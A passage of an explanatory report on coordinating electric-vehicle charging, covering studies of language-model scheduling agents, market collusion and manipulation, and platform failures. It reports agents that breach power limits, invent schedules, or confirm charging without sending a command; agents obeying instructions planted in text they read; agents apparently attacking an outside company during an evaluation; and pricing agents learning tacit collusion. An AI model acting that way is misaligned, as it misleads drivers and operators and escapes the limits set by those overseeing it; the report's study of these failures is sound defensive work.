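- Use unseen days, and make some of them unusual. Zhang and colleagues tested on days from the same months as the training days, which says little about a new tariff or an exceptional winter. Tang and colleagues set a harder test by holding back three whole months. The annual costs that Tayefi and colleagues report seem to include days used in training.

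- Break some devices. Tang and colleagues took cars offline for a while and found that rewards recovered. In the Smart2Charge simulation, losing ten agents cut coordination success by 12 percentage points and losing 25 cut it by 35. Sharif and colleagues call the second case a breakdown, yet conclude that the system can tolerate about 60 failures. Tests should also include frozen meter readings, late prices and chargers that ignore commands, and should check whether the transformer stays within its limit during the fault.

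- Add controllers it did not train with. Some cars on the street should run a cheapest-slot optimiser, some should charge on arrival, and some should use another company's learned controller. If the software also sets prices, it needs separate checks for collusion.

- Report service to the worst-off driver. An average shortfall of 3.7 percentage points among 200 cars could mean that every car left slightly short, or that 15 cars left half a battery short while the rest were full. The test should give the largest shortfall and the number of drivers who missed their target, and show whether the same drivers lose out every night.

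## Giving language-model agents a role in scheduling

Optimisers and learned controllers require numerical inputs, but drivers say things like "full by seven, keep it cheap". A language model can translate that request into parameters for other software. It can also run a solver and explain the result to the driver, or choose the charging hours itself and send them to the charger. It has more opportunities to make mistakes as it takes on more of this work.

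### One request, three roles

Suppose a driver plugs in at 18:00 and types that request. The car's 60 kWh battery is 65% full, so it needs 21 kWh, which takes three hours at 7 kW. Electricity costs 30p per kWh until midnight, 12p from midnight to 05:00, 8p from 05:00 to 08:00 and 30p after that. The cheapest schedule that meets the deadline runs from 04:00 to 07:00 and costs £1.96.

A model used as a translator produces only an energy need, a deadline and a goal. It might read "seven" as seven tomorrow evening, or take "full" to mean the 80% at which this car normally stops. The optimiser then finds the best schedule for the wrong problem, and the schedule passes a check against the model's deadline. A model that reads each of four parameters correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole request right only 81% of the time. The app can catch most of these errors by showing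 the driver "100% by 07:00 tomorrow, £1.96" before charging starts. If the driver doesn't reply, the earlier deadline is the safer guess. Here it costs 28p more, but the later one would leave the car 7 kWh short in the morning.

A language model that runs the solver can give it yesterday's prices or misreport its answer. If the solver finds that only 14 kWh can be delivered before the deadline but the model tells the driver the car will be full, the driver may plan a trip the car doesn't have enough charge for, even though the schedule is sound. Copying the figures directly from the solver's output into the driver's message prevents this misreporting.

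When the model sets the charging schedule itself, it looks up the prices, picks a start time and sends the command. It may interpret the deadline correctly but still start charging too late to meet it, or tell the driver that charging is scheduled without having sent a command.

| Error | Charging hours | Cost | Energy added by 07:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 04:00–07:00 | £1.96 | 21 kWh |
| "Seven" read as tomorrow evening | 05:00–08:00 | £1.68 | 14 kWh |
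| "Full" read as 80% | 05:00–06:17 | £0.72 | 9 kWh |
| Right deadline, start half an hour late | 04:30–07:30 | £1.82 | 17.5 kWh |
| Confirmation without a command | None | £0 | 0 kWh |

Every error in the table lowers the bill, so a test that compared only costs would rank all of them above the correct schedule.

### The same cars with and without a solver

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, measured how much the solver matters. They used 20 days of charging records from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and simulated a site limit of 50 kW. Electricity cost 45 cents per kWh from 16:00 to 21:00 and 12 cents at other times. The task was to deliver as much of the requested energy as possible, at low cost, before each car left.

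In the tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each either wrote the whole schedule from a text description or extracted the parameters and passed them to an optimiser. The table gives daily averages over five runs.

| Method | Cost | Peak load (kW) | Energy not delivered (kWh) | Sessions fully served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | $100.83 | 47.4 | 27.8 | 71% |
| Either model with the solver | $100.83 | 47.4 | 27.8 | 71% |
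| GPT-4o alone | $95.29 | 76.9 | 209.5 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | $62.84 | 28.1 | 264.6 | 28% |

Even the solver left some cars short, because the site couldn't supply them all. The models working alone left seven to ten times as much energy undelivered. Rojas and colleagues write that both models broke the 50 kW limit, but Sonnet's average peak was only 28 kW, so it can have exceeded the limit on only some days. Its main failure was giving the cars too little energy. GPT-4o's schedules cost only $5.54 less than the solver's, even though they left another 182 kWh undelivered, which would have cost at least $21.80 to supply. GPT-4o must have charged cars more in the expensive hours or sent power to cars that had left or didn't need it.

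Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that it is no surprise the models matched the solver when they used it, since the solver did the calculation. The useful result is that neither model misread a request or misreported an answer in any of these runs. But their published example states exact arrival times, departure times and energy needs for seven cars, which leaves much less to interpret than a request like "full by seven". The language model also took about 30 seconds a day, while the solver took less than one second. An operator whose app already collects the deadline and battery level in two boxes would gain little from adding a language model.

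### Deadlines, power limits and impossible requests

Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested models that set schedules themselves. In a simulated household, their agent had to schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a six-hour car charge at 7.4 kW. It could look up real half-hourly prices from the Octopus Agile tariff, find cheap periods, start appliances and report that a request was impossible.

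On 12 ordinary days, nearly all the runs scheduled every appliance, and most found the cheapest possible plan. The researchers then wrote 13 harder scenarios. In some, the cheapest hours ended after the car's departure. In others, a 9 kW limit meant the car couldn't charge while another appliance was running, or the car couldn't finish charging in time. They repeated the tests with a second prompt, which told the model to put hard limits before cost and to report impossible requests.

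| Model | Cheapest plan found on ordinary days | Compliance across the harder scenarios | Kept to 9 kW (first / second prompt) | Reported impossible requests (first / second prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 65% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 86% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 92% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72% | 72% | 100% / 100% | 17% / 67% |
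| Llama-3.3 70B | 36% | 50% | 50% / 67% | 50% / 0% |

GPT-4o-mini was perfect on ordinary days but broke the power limit every time, with either prompt. The researchers still chose it for their later tests because the selection rule they had set in advance covered cost, deadlines and impossible requests but not the power limit. A company that used similar criteria could make the same mistake.

Clearer instructions helped some models but made others perform worse. With the second prompt, Llama stopped reporting impossible requests altogether. Qwen also invented schedules for some of these requests in seven runs, and Llama did so in six.

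In one scenario with no slack before a 06:30 deadline, Claude and Gemini both stated the deadline correctly but started charging the car half an hour too late, with either prompt. A reviewer who read only their explanations would have approved the plan. When the software had to extract Claude's actions from ordinary text instead of receiving them in a fixed format, half of Claude's runs failed. In 89% of the failures with a single appliance, Claude confirmed a schedule without issuing the command to start the appliance.

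A better model wouldn't save much money here, though newer models may do better on all these tests, and several of the models tested are small or cheap versions. Over one replayed week, the household's costs were between £24.63 and £25.00 with the agents based on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Claude, £24.62 with an optimiser that ignored the solar forecast, and £51.27 with a simple off-peak timer. The saving over the timer comes from using the price data, which doesn't require a language model.

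Jonah and colleagues conclude that separate software should check every committed schedule before a device acts on it. *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a home scheduler that works this way. Language models propose plans for appliances, car charging and heating. A fixed program then reconstructs the combined plan and checks its format, appliance cycles, power, indoor temperatures and any limit on the home's total power. A plan that fails doesn't run. A check like this would catch the late start, the overload and the missing command, but not a misread deadline.

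### Choosing a strategy for forty homes

A language model can cause harm even when it doesn't set the schedules. In *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a deliberately narrow role. Forty simulated homes shared a feeder with an import limit of 1.1 MW and a minimum voltage. The model chose a planning strategy and decided which homes to ask for reductions and how strongly to ask. It also wrote the messages and estimated how much they would influence some of the households. Ordinary code calculated the schedules and power flows.

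The strategies included planning once for the whole day, replanning after each hour's response, and simulating several complete schedules before choosing one. The score combined excess imports, low voltage and unnecessary reductions, and lower was better. Simulating several schedules scored 1,277 and hourly replanning scored 1,550. When Llama chose for itself, it picked hourly replanning in all five runs but scored 2,012, because its other settings were worse than the fixed ones used in the comparison. Its choice of whom to ask and how accounted for more of the loss than its choice of strategy.

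The researchers then planted a fault in the code that made the controller often choose homes with little influence on the voltage and request smaller reductions. The total voltage shortfall rose to 2.68 times its earlier level, but a check that the controller was following its declared strategy still passed every time. A simulation of the feeder revealed the problem because it measured the voltage rather than checking the plan.

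Response time also limits what such an agent can do. In a separate test on a shared server, Llama typically took 2.5 seconds to state its strategy, but one reply in twenty took more than 23 seconds. These delays are acceptable when scheduling charging for a car parked until morning, but far too long for responding to a sudden drop in grid frequency.

### Persuading households

Some designs use a language model to ask people for flexibility instead of paying them for it. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids*, simulated 30 households deciding whether to cut demand, again with Llama-3.3-70B. Each household does best if it keeps using power while its neighbours cut back. Every fifth round, a coordinating agent sent a message to six households. The agent either wrote the message freely or first chose its target group, strength and theme,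 such as money or moral duty.

When the researchers asked the model to act as each household, it agreed to cut demand almost every time, whatever the conditions. They therefore used a formula to set the probability that a household would cut demand, and let the model adjust it by at most 30 percentage points. Language models that agree this readily could make almost any programme look successful in tests on simulated customers.

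In the last ten rounds, households cut demand 33.3% of the time with structured messages, 27.0% with free-form messages and 28.0% with no messages. The gain from structured messages over no messages was 16 decisions out of 300, which could be chance because each condition was run on only one simulated network. The gain also depended on who received the messages. The 33.3% came from sending structured messages to well-connected households. When random households received them instead, the rate was 27.0%, slightly lower than with no messages.

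Even if the average effect is real, persuasion puts most of the burden on the people who are easiest to persuade. The simulated idealists cut demand about twice as often as the opportunists, and a household that cuts back while its neighbour doesn't gets the worst payoff in the game. A payment for each kWh at least compensates the people who respond. The researchers also warn that a system that persuades households could use fear or single out particular groups.

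### Negotiating for the driver

In *Conversational Demand Response*, El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and colleagues (2026) give both the aggregator and the home a language-model agent. The aggregator's agent asks the home for a reduction at a stated payment. The home's agent uses an optimiser to plan the day with and without the request. If the battery can't deliver the full reduction, the agent searches for the largest one possible. It then explains the cost and the payment to the resident, and commits only after the resident approves. Simulated exchanges using the model GPT-OSS-120B took less than 12 seconds.

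The test scenarios cover accepting a request, refusing one and updating the home's details. Negotiating the payment would raise a harder problem. Suppose a driver would accept £2 to delay charging and the aggregator would pay up to £6. If the driver's agent reveals that £2 is enough, the aggregator has no reason to offer more, and the driver may miss out on up to £4 without knowing it. An agent supplied by the aggregator has a conflict of interest. Under the VCG mechanism, the agent could safely report the £2, because a driver's own report doesn't set the price. A fixed menu of offers also avoids the problem, since the driver only has to choose one.

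### Whose instructions, and how much authority

A scheduling agent reads text from many sources, including calendars, tariff notices and messages from aggregators. Any of these could contain a sentence that looks like an instruction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. It cites a test of 30 agents on 1,054 cases, in which an agent based on GPT-4, a 2023 model, obeyed planted instructions about a quarter of the time. Training models to give trusted instructions more weight reduces the risk but does not remove it.

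Restricting what the agent can do is more dependable, because it works even when the model follows a planted instruction. If the charger accepts only schedules that fill the example car by 07:00, the worst such an instruction can do is move charging into the 30p hours. The driver then pays £6.30 instead of £1.96, which is annoying but bearable. The same text could reach thousands of agents at once, so limits at each device also matter.

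Restrictions also settle how much authority the driver has delegated. Someone going on holiday might tell the agent to earn as much as possible from the car. That could mean choosing better charging hours, but also emptying the battery, signing a new contract or inflating a baseline. In the design of El Makroum and colleagues, the aggregator's agent can update a household's preferences itself but must refer contract changes elsewhere. A driver's agent needs similar boundaries:

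- permission to change charging hours, within a minimum battery level and a maximum cost;
- a requirement to ask before selling energy or accepting a later departure;
- no access to contracts, tariffs or other people's chargers;
- an expiry date, after which the charger goes back to its normal schedule.

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because GPT-4o-mini's repeated breaches of the 9 kW limit show that writing them in the prompt is not enough. It is also unsafe to assume that an agent will do only what it was asked to do. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, in July. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and the incident did not concern energy.

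### Checking with separate data

A checker can approve an unsafe plan if its information is wrong. On the street with ten cars, the homes use 50 kW in slot 1 and the transformer's limit is 80 kW. Suppose a faulty meter reports that the homes use only 20 kW. The agent calculates that 60 kW is available and schedules eight cars, which draw 56 kW. The checker adds 56 to 20, gets 76 kW and approves the plan, but the transformer actually carries 106 kW.

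The agent and the checker both calculated correctly, and a second checker using the same meter would also approve the plan. If the meter is wrong one night in a hundred, adding more checkers that use it does not reduce that risk. If a second meter failed equally often but for unrelated reasons, the chance of both being wrong on the same night would be one in ten thousand. Similarly, Xia (2026) argues in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that in local grids, agreement between an agent and a checker that share their evidence provides no independent assurance.

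The same applies to the driver's departure time. If the model records 07:00 as 08:00, a checker that takes its deadline from the model will approve charging until 08:00. The checker needs the time the driver confirmed on the screen, stored where the model can't change it. For the transformer's load, the best separate source is a second meter. Without one, the checker can compare the reading with those from the same hour on recent nights, and hold back some of the charging when a street that normally uses 50 kW appears to be using only 20 kW.

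## Checking bids and prices for collusion and market manipulation

A charging schedule can pass every physical check and still cost the operator far more than it should. One possible cause is market power, where an aggregator controls most of the flexible cars in an area and can charge a high price because the operator can't get enough flexibility elsewhere. Another is tacit collusion, where rival companies' software keeps prices high without communicating. A third is increase-decrease ("inc-dec") gaming, where a company buys electricity that would overload a line and is then paid not to use it. Each leaves different patterns in the bids, and a remedy for one may not work on the others.

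### When the operator has nobody else to call

Suppose a distribution operator needs 10 MW of turn-down for an hour. Aggregator A offers 8 MW, B offers 4 MW and C offers 3 MW. The quickest test for market power is to remove bidders from the auction and compare the remaining offers with the operator's need.

| Bidder removed | Left from the others (MW) | Share of the need |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 70% |
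| B | 11 | 110% |
| C | 12 | 120% |
| B and C together | 8 | 80% |

The operator has to buy at least 3 MW from A, whatever A charges. If the competitive price is £100 per MWh, A earns £800 by selling everything at that price. If every seller receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer, A can ask for £300 per MWh, sell only the 3 MW that nobody else can supply, and earn £900. Neither B nor C could raise the price this way alone, but they could together, so the operator should check who owns them and whose software writes their bids.

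A test for market power has to account for the limits of the power lines. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated a market in which learned controllers set the bids and four generators with a combined 157 MW served at most 96 MW of demand. Removing the largest generator still leaves 115 MW, so judging by total capacity alone, the market can do without any one of them. When the lines were large enough never to fill up, prices were only modestly above the competitive level. With the lines' normal limits, the markups were much higher, because a cheap generator behind a full line can't compete. For an aggregator of electric cars, the relevant market may be as small as the area served by a single substation.

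They measure the markup as

(observed price − competitive price) / competitive price,

where the competitive price comes from rerunning the market with every bidder stating its true cost. A gas plant's cost is mostly fuel, which an outsider can estimate. The cost of delaying a car is harder to pin down. A car parked until morning can wait for almost nothing, but in the survey that El Amrani and colleagues used, drivers wanted $31 on average to leave an hour later. If that hour postpones 7 kWh of charging, an honest bid would exceed $4,400 per MWh. Without departure times, a market monitor can't tell whether a bid of that size is honest.

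### Why a rival might not undercut

Two aggregators sell flexibility to the same operator. If both ask a high price, each earns 10 per period. If one undercuts, it earns 15 in that period, after which they compete and earn 6 each. Let δ be the weight a company gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping the price high is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ),

and undercutting is worth

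15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the high price holds if 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, which means

δ ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56.

Companies that bid every half-hour meet this condition easily, because money that arrives half an hour later is worth almost as much. Whether the rival notices matters more. If the rival takes n periods to respond, the undercutter earns 15 in each of them, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 5/9. With δ at 0.99, the high price survives even if the rival needs 58 periods to notice. An operator that publishes every company's bids at once helps rivals notice sooner.

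The punishment also has to last at least two periods, because each period of competition costs the undercutter 4 compared with the high price, and the gain from undercutting is 5. Two periods are enough if δ is at least 0.72.

Charging stations may find high prices easier to sustain than this. In the earlier example, two equal stations shared 100 cars, and each owner charged a fee of £10 and earned £500. If both charged £15, each would earn £750. An owner who cut the fee to £13 would earn £780, attracting only ten more cars because the extra cars would lengthen the queue. The owner would gain £30 by undercutting but lose £250 in each later period if fees fell back to £10, so δ only has to be about 0.11. This assumes that every driver has to charge at one of the two stations, which is roughly true on a motorway and much less true in a town.

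The inequality shows that high prices can last once both companies charge them, but not that software would ever reach those prices, since always competing is also an equilibrium.

### Software that finds the high price

In the founding experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning agents compete repeatedly in a standard market model. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated rewards. If the state includes past prices, an agent can learn to punish price cuts by setting a high price after a high price and a low one after a cut. The agents consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one agent cut its price, the others lowered theirs for a limited period, then gradually returned to the high price. The result held when the researchers varied the number of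 firms and gave them different costs or demand.

Field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which post prices and compete with their neighbours much as public chargers do. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but there is no public record of which stations adopted it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from abrupt changes in each station's pricing. They used decisions by each brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect, because a station might adopt the software in response to changes in its local market, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison.

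Adopting the pricing software raised margins only at stations with competitors. An earlier working paper by Assad estimated the rise at 9%. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern is consistent with weaker competition, but the researchers couldn't see the programs, so they couldn't tell whether the software had learned to punish price cuts or just followed a rule such as matching a neighbour's price.

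Language models can reach high prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), language-model agents kept prices above the competitive level in a market where products differed slightly. Each agent read recent prices, including its rival's, and chose one price per period. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested a market with stronger price competition, where products were identical and the cheapest seller took every customer. Agents with the same set-up still kept prices high.

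In a different set-up, two agents moved towards competitive prices instead. Every 25 periods, each agent's model read a summary of its own profits and assigned a probability to each possible price, and ordinary code drew prices from those probabilities until the next update. When Bichler and colleagues mixed agents with different set-ups, one could hold a high price while the other stayed just below it and took the customers, and both prices could remain above cost. An auditor who checks only the prompt and the name of the model would miss the settings that changed these results.

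*Tacit algorithmic collusion in deep reinforcement learning guided price competition* (2024) uses competition over electric vehicle charging prices as its test case.

### Long training and simple markets

Critics object that the agents in these experiments need more practice than a real market allows, and that small changes can remove the result. Bichler and colleagues cite later studies in which the outcome of Q-learning depended on how much the agents experimented, how the market worked and whether rivals used the same algorithm. Their own tests paired seven standard learning methods in every combination for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price, but two UCB agents paired with each other stayed close to the highest price allowed.

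The long training times also support the critics. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained their bidders on 100,000 market rounds, which would take more than 11 years in an hourly market, and kept demand and costs constant. A company could train its bidders in a simulator, but only against simulated rivals.

Customers get little protection from algorithms that are slow to learn competitive prices, though. In tests by Bichler and colleagues, pairs of learners that couldn't work out what other prices would have earned them took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle at competitive prices, or 34 years if prices change every half-hour. Learners that could work this out from the rival's price settled within 10,000 periods, or about seven months. Language-model agents adapted much faster than the slow learners and profited by undercutting their still-high prices.

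The objection therefore refutes the general claim that learning software ends up colluding. An operator still can't assume that a particular product will compete, especially as the German margins rose in a real market with changing costs and demand. It has to test the software and settings its bidders actually use.

### Telling collusion from market power

High prices alone can't show which problem the operator has. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou propose three tests on the trained bidders:

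- Force one bidder to maximise its immediate profit and see whether the others lower their bids, cut its earnings and later forgive it.
- Retrain the bidders with almost no memory and little weight on future profit. Collusion should then be harder to learn.
- Let the bidders take turns choosing their most profitable immediate response. If they were colluding, the first to move should gain at first and end up worse off.

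The researchers screened 18 versions of their market and ran the tests on three with high prices. Two versions passed all three tests, which is consistent with collusion. The third passed none, so its high prices probably came from market power behind the congested power lines. The researchers chose these three versions because they looked suspicious, so the results can't be used to estimate how common collusion would be.

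The second test's result was less clear than the verdict suggests. Bids should have fallen, but they mostly stayed high in all three versions. The punishment did disappear in the two suspicious versions, and the researchers counted that as support. The bidders had apparently learned to punish, but much of the high price would have existed anyway, so breaking up the collusion would save customers less than expanding the line would.

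These tests require a copy of the bidding software that the tester can retrain or run in a simulator. An operator could require automated bidders to provide one as a condition of entry. The tester can also run the punishment test without retraining the software, by feeding it a false price cut and watching how it responds.

### Buying electricity in order not to use it

Most European countries have one wholesale price across a large zone. The day-ahead market doesn't account for the limits of power lines inside the zone, so grid operators deal with any overload afterwards through redispatch. Where they invite offers for redispatch, the same electricity has two prices, one for the zone and one for the location.

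Suppose the lines into a district can carry 50 MWh between 18:00 and 19:00, and customers there need exactly that amount. An aggregator buys another 10 MWh for delivery there at €60 per MWh, although it has no use for it. The planned flow is now 60 MWh, so the operator pays the aggregator €150 per MWh not to use its 10 MWh. The aggregator spends €600 and receives €1,500, a gain of €900. The lines carry 50 MWh, as they would have if the aggregator had stayed out of the market.

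If the operator doesn't call and the aggregator has to sell the 10 MWh at €40, the aggregator loses €200. The trick is profitable on average if the chance of a call is above 200/1,100, or about 18%.

With flexible cars, the risk is smaller and the manipulation is harder to detect. Suppose the cars need 10 MWh by morning and electricity costs €50 per MWh at night. An honest aggregator buys it then for €500. A strategic one buys electricity for 18:00 at €600, accepts €1,500 from the operator to cancel the charging, and then buys electricity at night for €500. It ends the night €400 ahead, which is again €900 better than the honest aggregator. If the operator doesn't call, the cars charge at 18:00 for €100 more than at night, so a 10% chance of a call is enough to break even. As with baseline fraud, the operator pays for a change from a plan that the aggregator had no need to follow.

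In *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, Hirth and Schlecht (2020) showed that this doesn't require market power. In the example, a company too small to affect either price still makes €90 on every MWh. A market with hundreds of small aggregators would pass the removal test and still be open to the trick. In their model, firms that anticipate redispatch make congestion worse and earn windfall profits, and the design rewards investment in the wrong places. They trace the problem to the combination of a zonal market with a local one, so catching individual offenders won't solve it.

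In CEER's *Paper on redispatching* (2024), European energy regulators similarly expect rational bidders to exploit such openings eventually. Silani and Tindemans (2024), in *Stochastic Mean Field Game for Strategic Bidding of Consumers*, extended the theory from power stations to large numbers of electricity users on a local network. Their game has a single Nash equilibrium, so more experience with the market wouldn't lead users to an equilibrium where they bid more honestly.

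Hertie School's *EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming* describes how this also happened in practice after California opened a two-zone market in the late 1990s, when companies including Enron gamed the congestion within the zones. Regulators had judged the design flawed by 1999, but California did not replace it with separate prices for each location until 2009. In Britain, where lines between Scotland and England were filling up with wind power, the regulator kept the market design and in 2012 banned bids that brought generators "excessive benefits".

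### A simulated fleet that outsmarted itself

How much a fleet of cars can gain from increase-decrease gaming depends on prices. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues, 2025) simulates an aggregator with 15,000 cars at two points on a medium-voltage network, under rules based on those in the Netherlands. An optimiser planned the charging either to minimise day-ahead cost alone or to also account for redispatch income at €100 per MWh. In the second case, it moved planned charging to between 17:00 and 19:00, when cars were coming home and other demand was already high.

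The distribution operator's costs rose on both simulated days, but the aggregator didn't always benefit. On one day it expected to save about €404 by gaming but instead raised its own costs by 16.4%, because the actual day-ahead price was close to €100 and there was little to gain from selling the electricity back. Such losses might discourage a cautious aggregator, but the operator's costs rise whether or not the gaming is profitable.

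In the simulation, the operator defended itself with a connection contract that let it limit the aggregator's power for up to three hours a day, before the day-ahead market closed. The aggregator then couldn't credibly plan to use more power than the limit allowed. The contract reduced redispatch costs by 24.4% when the operator used it only against ordinary congestion, and by 31.0% when it also anticipated gaming. When the operator anticipated gaming, the aggregator's costs also fell by about 2%, because the limit kept it from making bad bets. The researchers treat these savings as upper bounds, because in the simulation both sides know each other's aims and the aggregator knows exactly when its cars will come and go.

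Other defences also have gaps. Capping the redispatch price at €70 in the first example would cut the gain from €900 to €100 and raise the break-even chance of a call from 18% to 67%, but it might also keep out honest drivers who would need €80 to wait. Choosing sellers at random makes manipulation riskier, but van der Holst and colleagues note that random selection needs many participants, and a local network may have only one or two. Companies could be paid for being available instead of for each reduction, but *Analysis of a capacity-based redispatch mechanism* found that this payment can attract participants who add to the congestion.

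Learned controllers can find this strategy without any employee choosing it, as happened with the battery software that inflated its baseline. Van der Holst and colleagues cite two studies in which simulated agents learned the strategy by trial and error, without information about the network or other agents' costs.

### What a bid log can show

To investigate any of this, the operator needs the bids, the prices and forecasts the software had when it made each one, the version and settings in use, and the cars' expected needs. For a language-model agent, the operator should also log the prompt, the history the agent read and any notes it keeps between decisions. Even with these records, most warning signs have an innocent explanation.

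| Conduct | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Offers rise when the operator can't do without the bidder | Drivers are less willing to wait at those hours |
| Tacit collusion | One price cut sets off others, then prices recover together | Wholesale costs fell and rose again |
| Inc-dec gaming | Purchases rise where redispatch is likely, and the company then sells them back | Cars come home at that time |
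| False unavailability | Devices drop out when delivery is expensive | Equipment fails under heavy use |

Comparing the electricity a fleet bought with what its cars used catches only crude inc-dec gaming, because a fleet that merely shifts its purchases to a congested hour still uses all the electricity it needs by morning. A better check compares evenings when the company expected a redispatch call with otherwise similar evenings when it didn't. If its cars come home at 18:00 every day but it buys electricity for 18:00 only when redispatch is likely, the arrival times don't explain the purchases.

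The monitor also needs to know what else a company owns. In 2019 FERC, the US energy regulator, found that the trading company Vitol had sold electricity in California at a loss to remove congestion that would have cost it money on a separate financial contract. To a monitor that saw only the electricity sales, they would look like a mistake.

### The Terra-Gen case and who answers for the software

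On 7 April 2026, FERC settled a case about false unavailability with Terra-Gen, a power company in California. The case concerned two resources, Mojave 89 and Mojave 90, and regulation down, a service in which a resource stands ready to reduce its output or absorb power when the grid has too much. FERC's enforcement staff investigated whether Terra-Gen had selectively avoided this duty between July 2020 and April 2022 by disconnecting the resources from the grid operator's automatic control or claiming outages without justification. According to Developments Today's *A California battery case is becoming a market warning shot*, the case involved battery storage, and Terra-Gen avoided the duty when local prices were high.

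Terra-Gen agreed to pay a penalty of $4,950,000 and return $681,007 plus interest. It admitted breaking the grid operator's rules and FERC's rule on market behaviour, and breaching its duty of candour in a compliance report from an earlier, unrelated settlement. It neither admitted nor denied market manipulation. Nothing in FERC's summary suggests that autonomous software made the choices. In an earlier battery case, in August 2024, Vista Energy Storage agreed to pay a total of $2.67 million over bids that its battery couldn't be expected to fulfil.

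An aggregator could do much the same with cars by marking them as unplugged whenever delivery became expensive. The charger's records would expose this if they went directly to the operator. Deterrence also depends on the penalty. If the $681,007 was Terra-Gen's whole gain, a company facing the same terms would lose money on average from cheating only if its chance of getting caught was above 12%.

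The split in Terra-Gen's admissions is useful to people writing rules for automated bidders. Proving manipulation usually requires proving intent, which is hard when a program found the strategy by itself. A rule that a device must be available when its owner says it is can be enforced without that proof. Competition law has a similar difficulty with tacit collusion, because it generally prohibits agreements, and two programs can learn separately to keep prices high without making an agreement.

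In these cases, liability fell on the companies in the market and sometimes on individuals. Vitol's settlement included penalties of $2,225,000 for the company and $75,000 for the trader Federico Corteggiano. An operator's contracts can likewise make whoever submits a bid responsible for it, even if another firm wrote the bidding software. The aggregator can then seek compensation from its software supplier, but the operator doesn't have to wait for them to settle who was at fault.

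## Limiting the harm from faults and attacks on shared platforms

An aggregator that bids honestly and keeps its promises to drivers can still disturb the grid if the platform that sends its commands malfunctions or is attacked. Chargers controlled by one platform are all exposed to its faults, so thousands of small devices can fail at once, like a single large power station.

### Two hundred thousand chargers, one fault

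Suppose a platform controls 200,000 chargers at 7 kW each, or 1.4 GW in total. If each charger has a 1% chance of breaking down on any night, and the breakdowns are unrelated, the platform would lose about 2,000 chargers (14 MW) on a typical night and almost never more than 2,200.

Suppose that on one night in a thousand, a fault in the platform stops all the chargers. On average, this fault removes only 1.4 MW, a tenth as much as the ordinary breakdowns. But when it happens, all 1.4 GW is lost at once, as much power as the North Sea Link cable from Norway can bring to Britain. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and spare chargers don't protect against it if they depend on the same platform.

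| Cause | What the chargers may do | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty software update | Stop, restart together or ignore their schedules | The software version |
| Wrong price feed | Start or stop at the same false price | The source of prices |
| Lost communications | All switch to the same fallback | The fallback rule |
| Stolen credentials | Follow an intruder's commands as if they were genuine | The account they trust |

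If all the chargers start together, the effect on the grid resembles the sudden loss of a power station. With the 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy assumed at the start, frequency falls by 0.23 hertz per second. If nothing responded, relays would cut off customers after about five seconds. If all the chargers stop together, frequency rises instead.

The 1.4 GW is an upper limit, because only cars that are plugged in and need energy can start charging. If three in ten chargers have such a car, demand jumps by 420 MW, and a platform would need about 667,000 chargers to cause a 1.4 GW jump. Fewer cars are needed if they can also supply power to the grid. A car that switches from drawing 7 kW to supplying 7 kW changes the balance by 14 kW, so 100,000 of them switching together would change it by 1.4 GW.

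### What ten random minutes can do

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, made by the UK government, require a charger to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its power. Each charger draws its own delay, to the nearest second, so the jump becomes a ramp of

1,400 MW / 600 seconds = 2.3 MW per second.

Chargers must also support a delay of up to 1,800 seconds (30 minutes). The table compares both delays with a simultaneous start, for cars that each charge for three hours.

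| | No delay | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in load | Instant | 2.3 MW per second | 0.8 MW per second |
| Time for frequency to fall 0.2 hertz, if nothing responds | 0.9 seconds | 32 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Highest load | 1.4 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.4 GW |
| Time at the highest load | 3 hours | 2 hours 50 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |

The delay gives batteries and power stations time to respond, but it leaves the peak as high as before and almost as long. To lower the peak, the platform must spread the starts over a period longer than the charging itself:

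highest load = total charger power × (charging time / spread of start times).

When each car takes three hours to charge, halving the peak requires spreading start times over six hours, so the last cars finish nine hours after the first ones start. Price-driven peaks therefore need a limit on total load as well as delayed starts.

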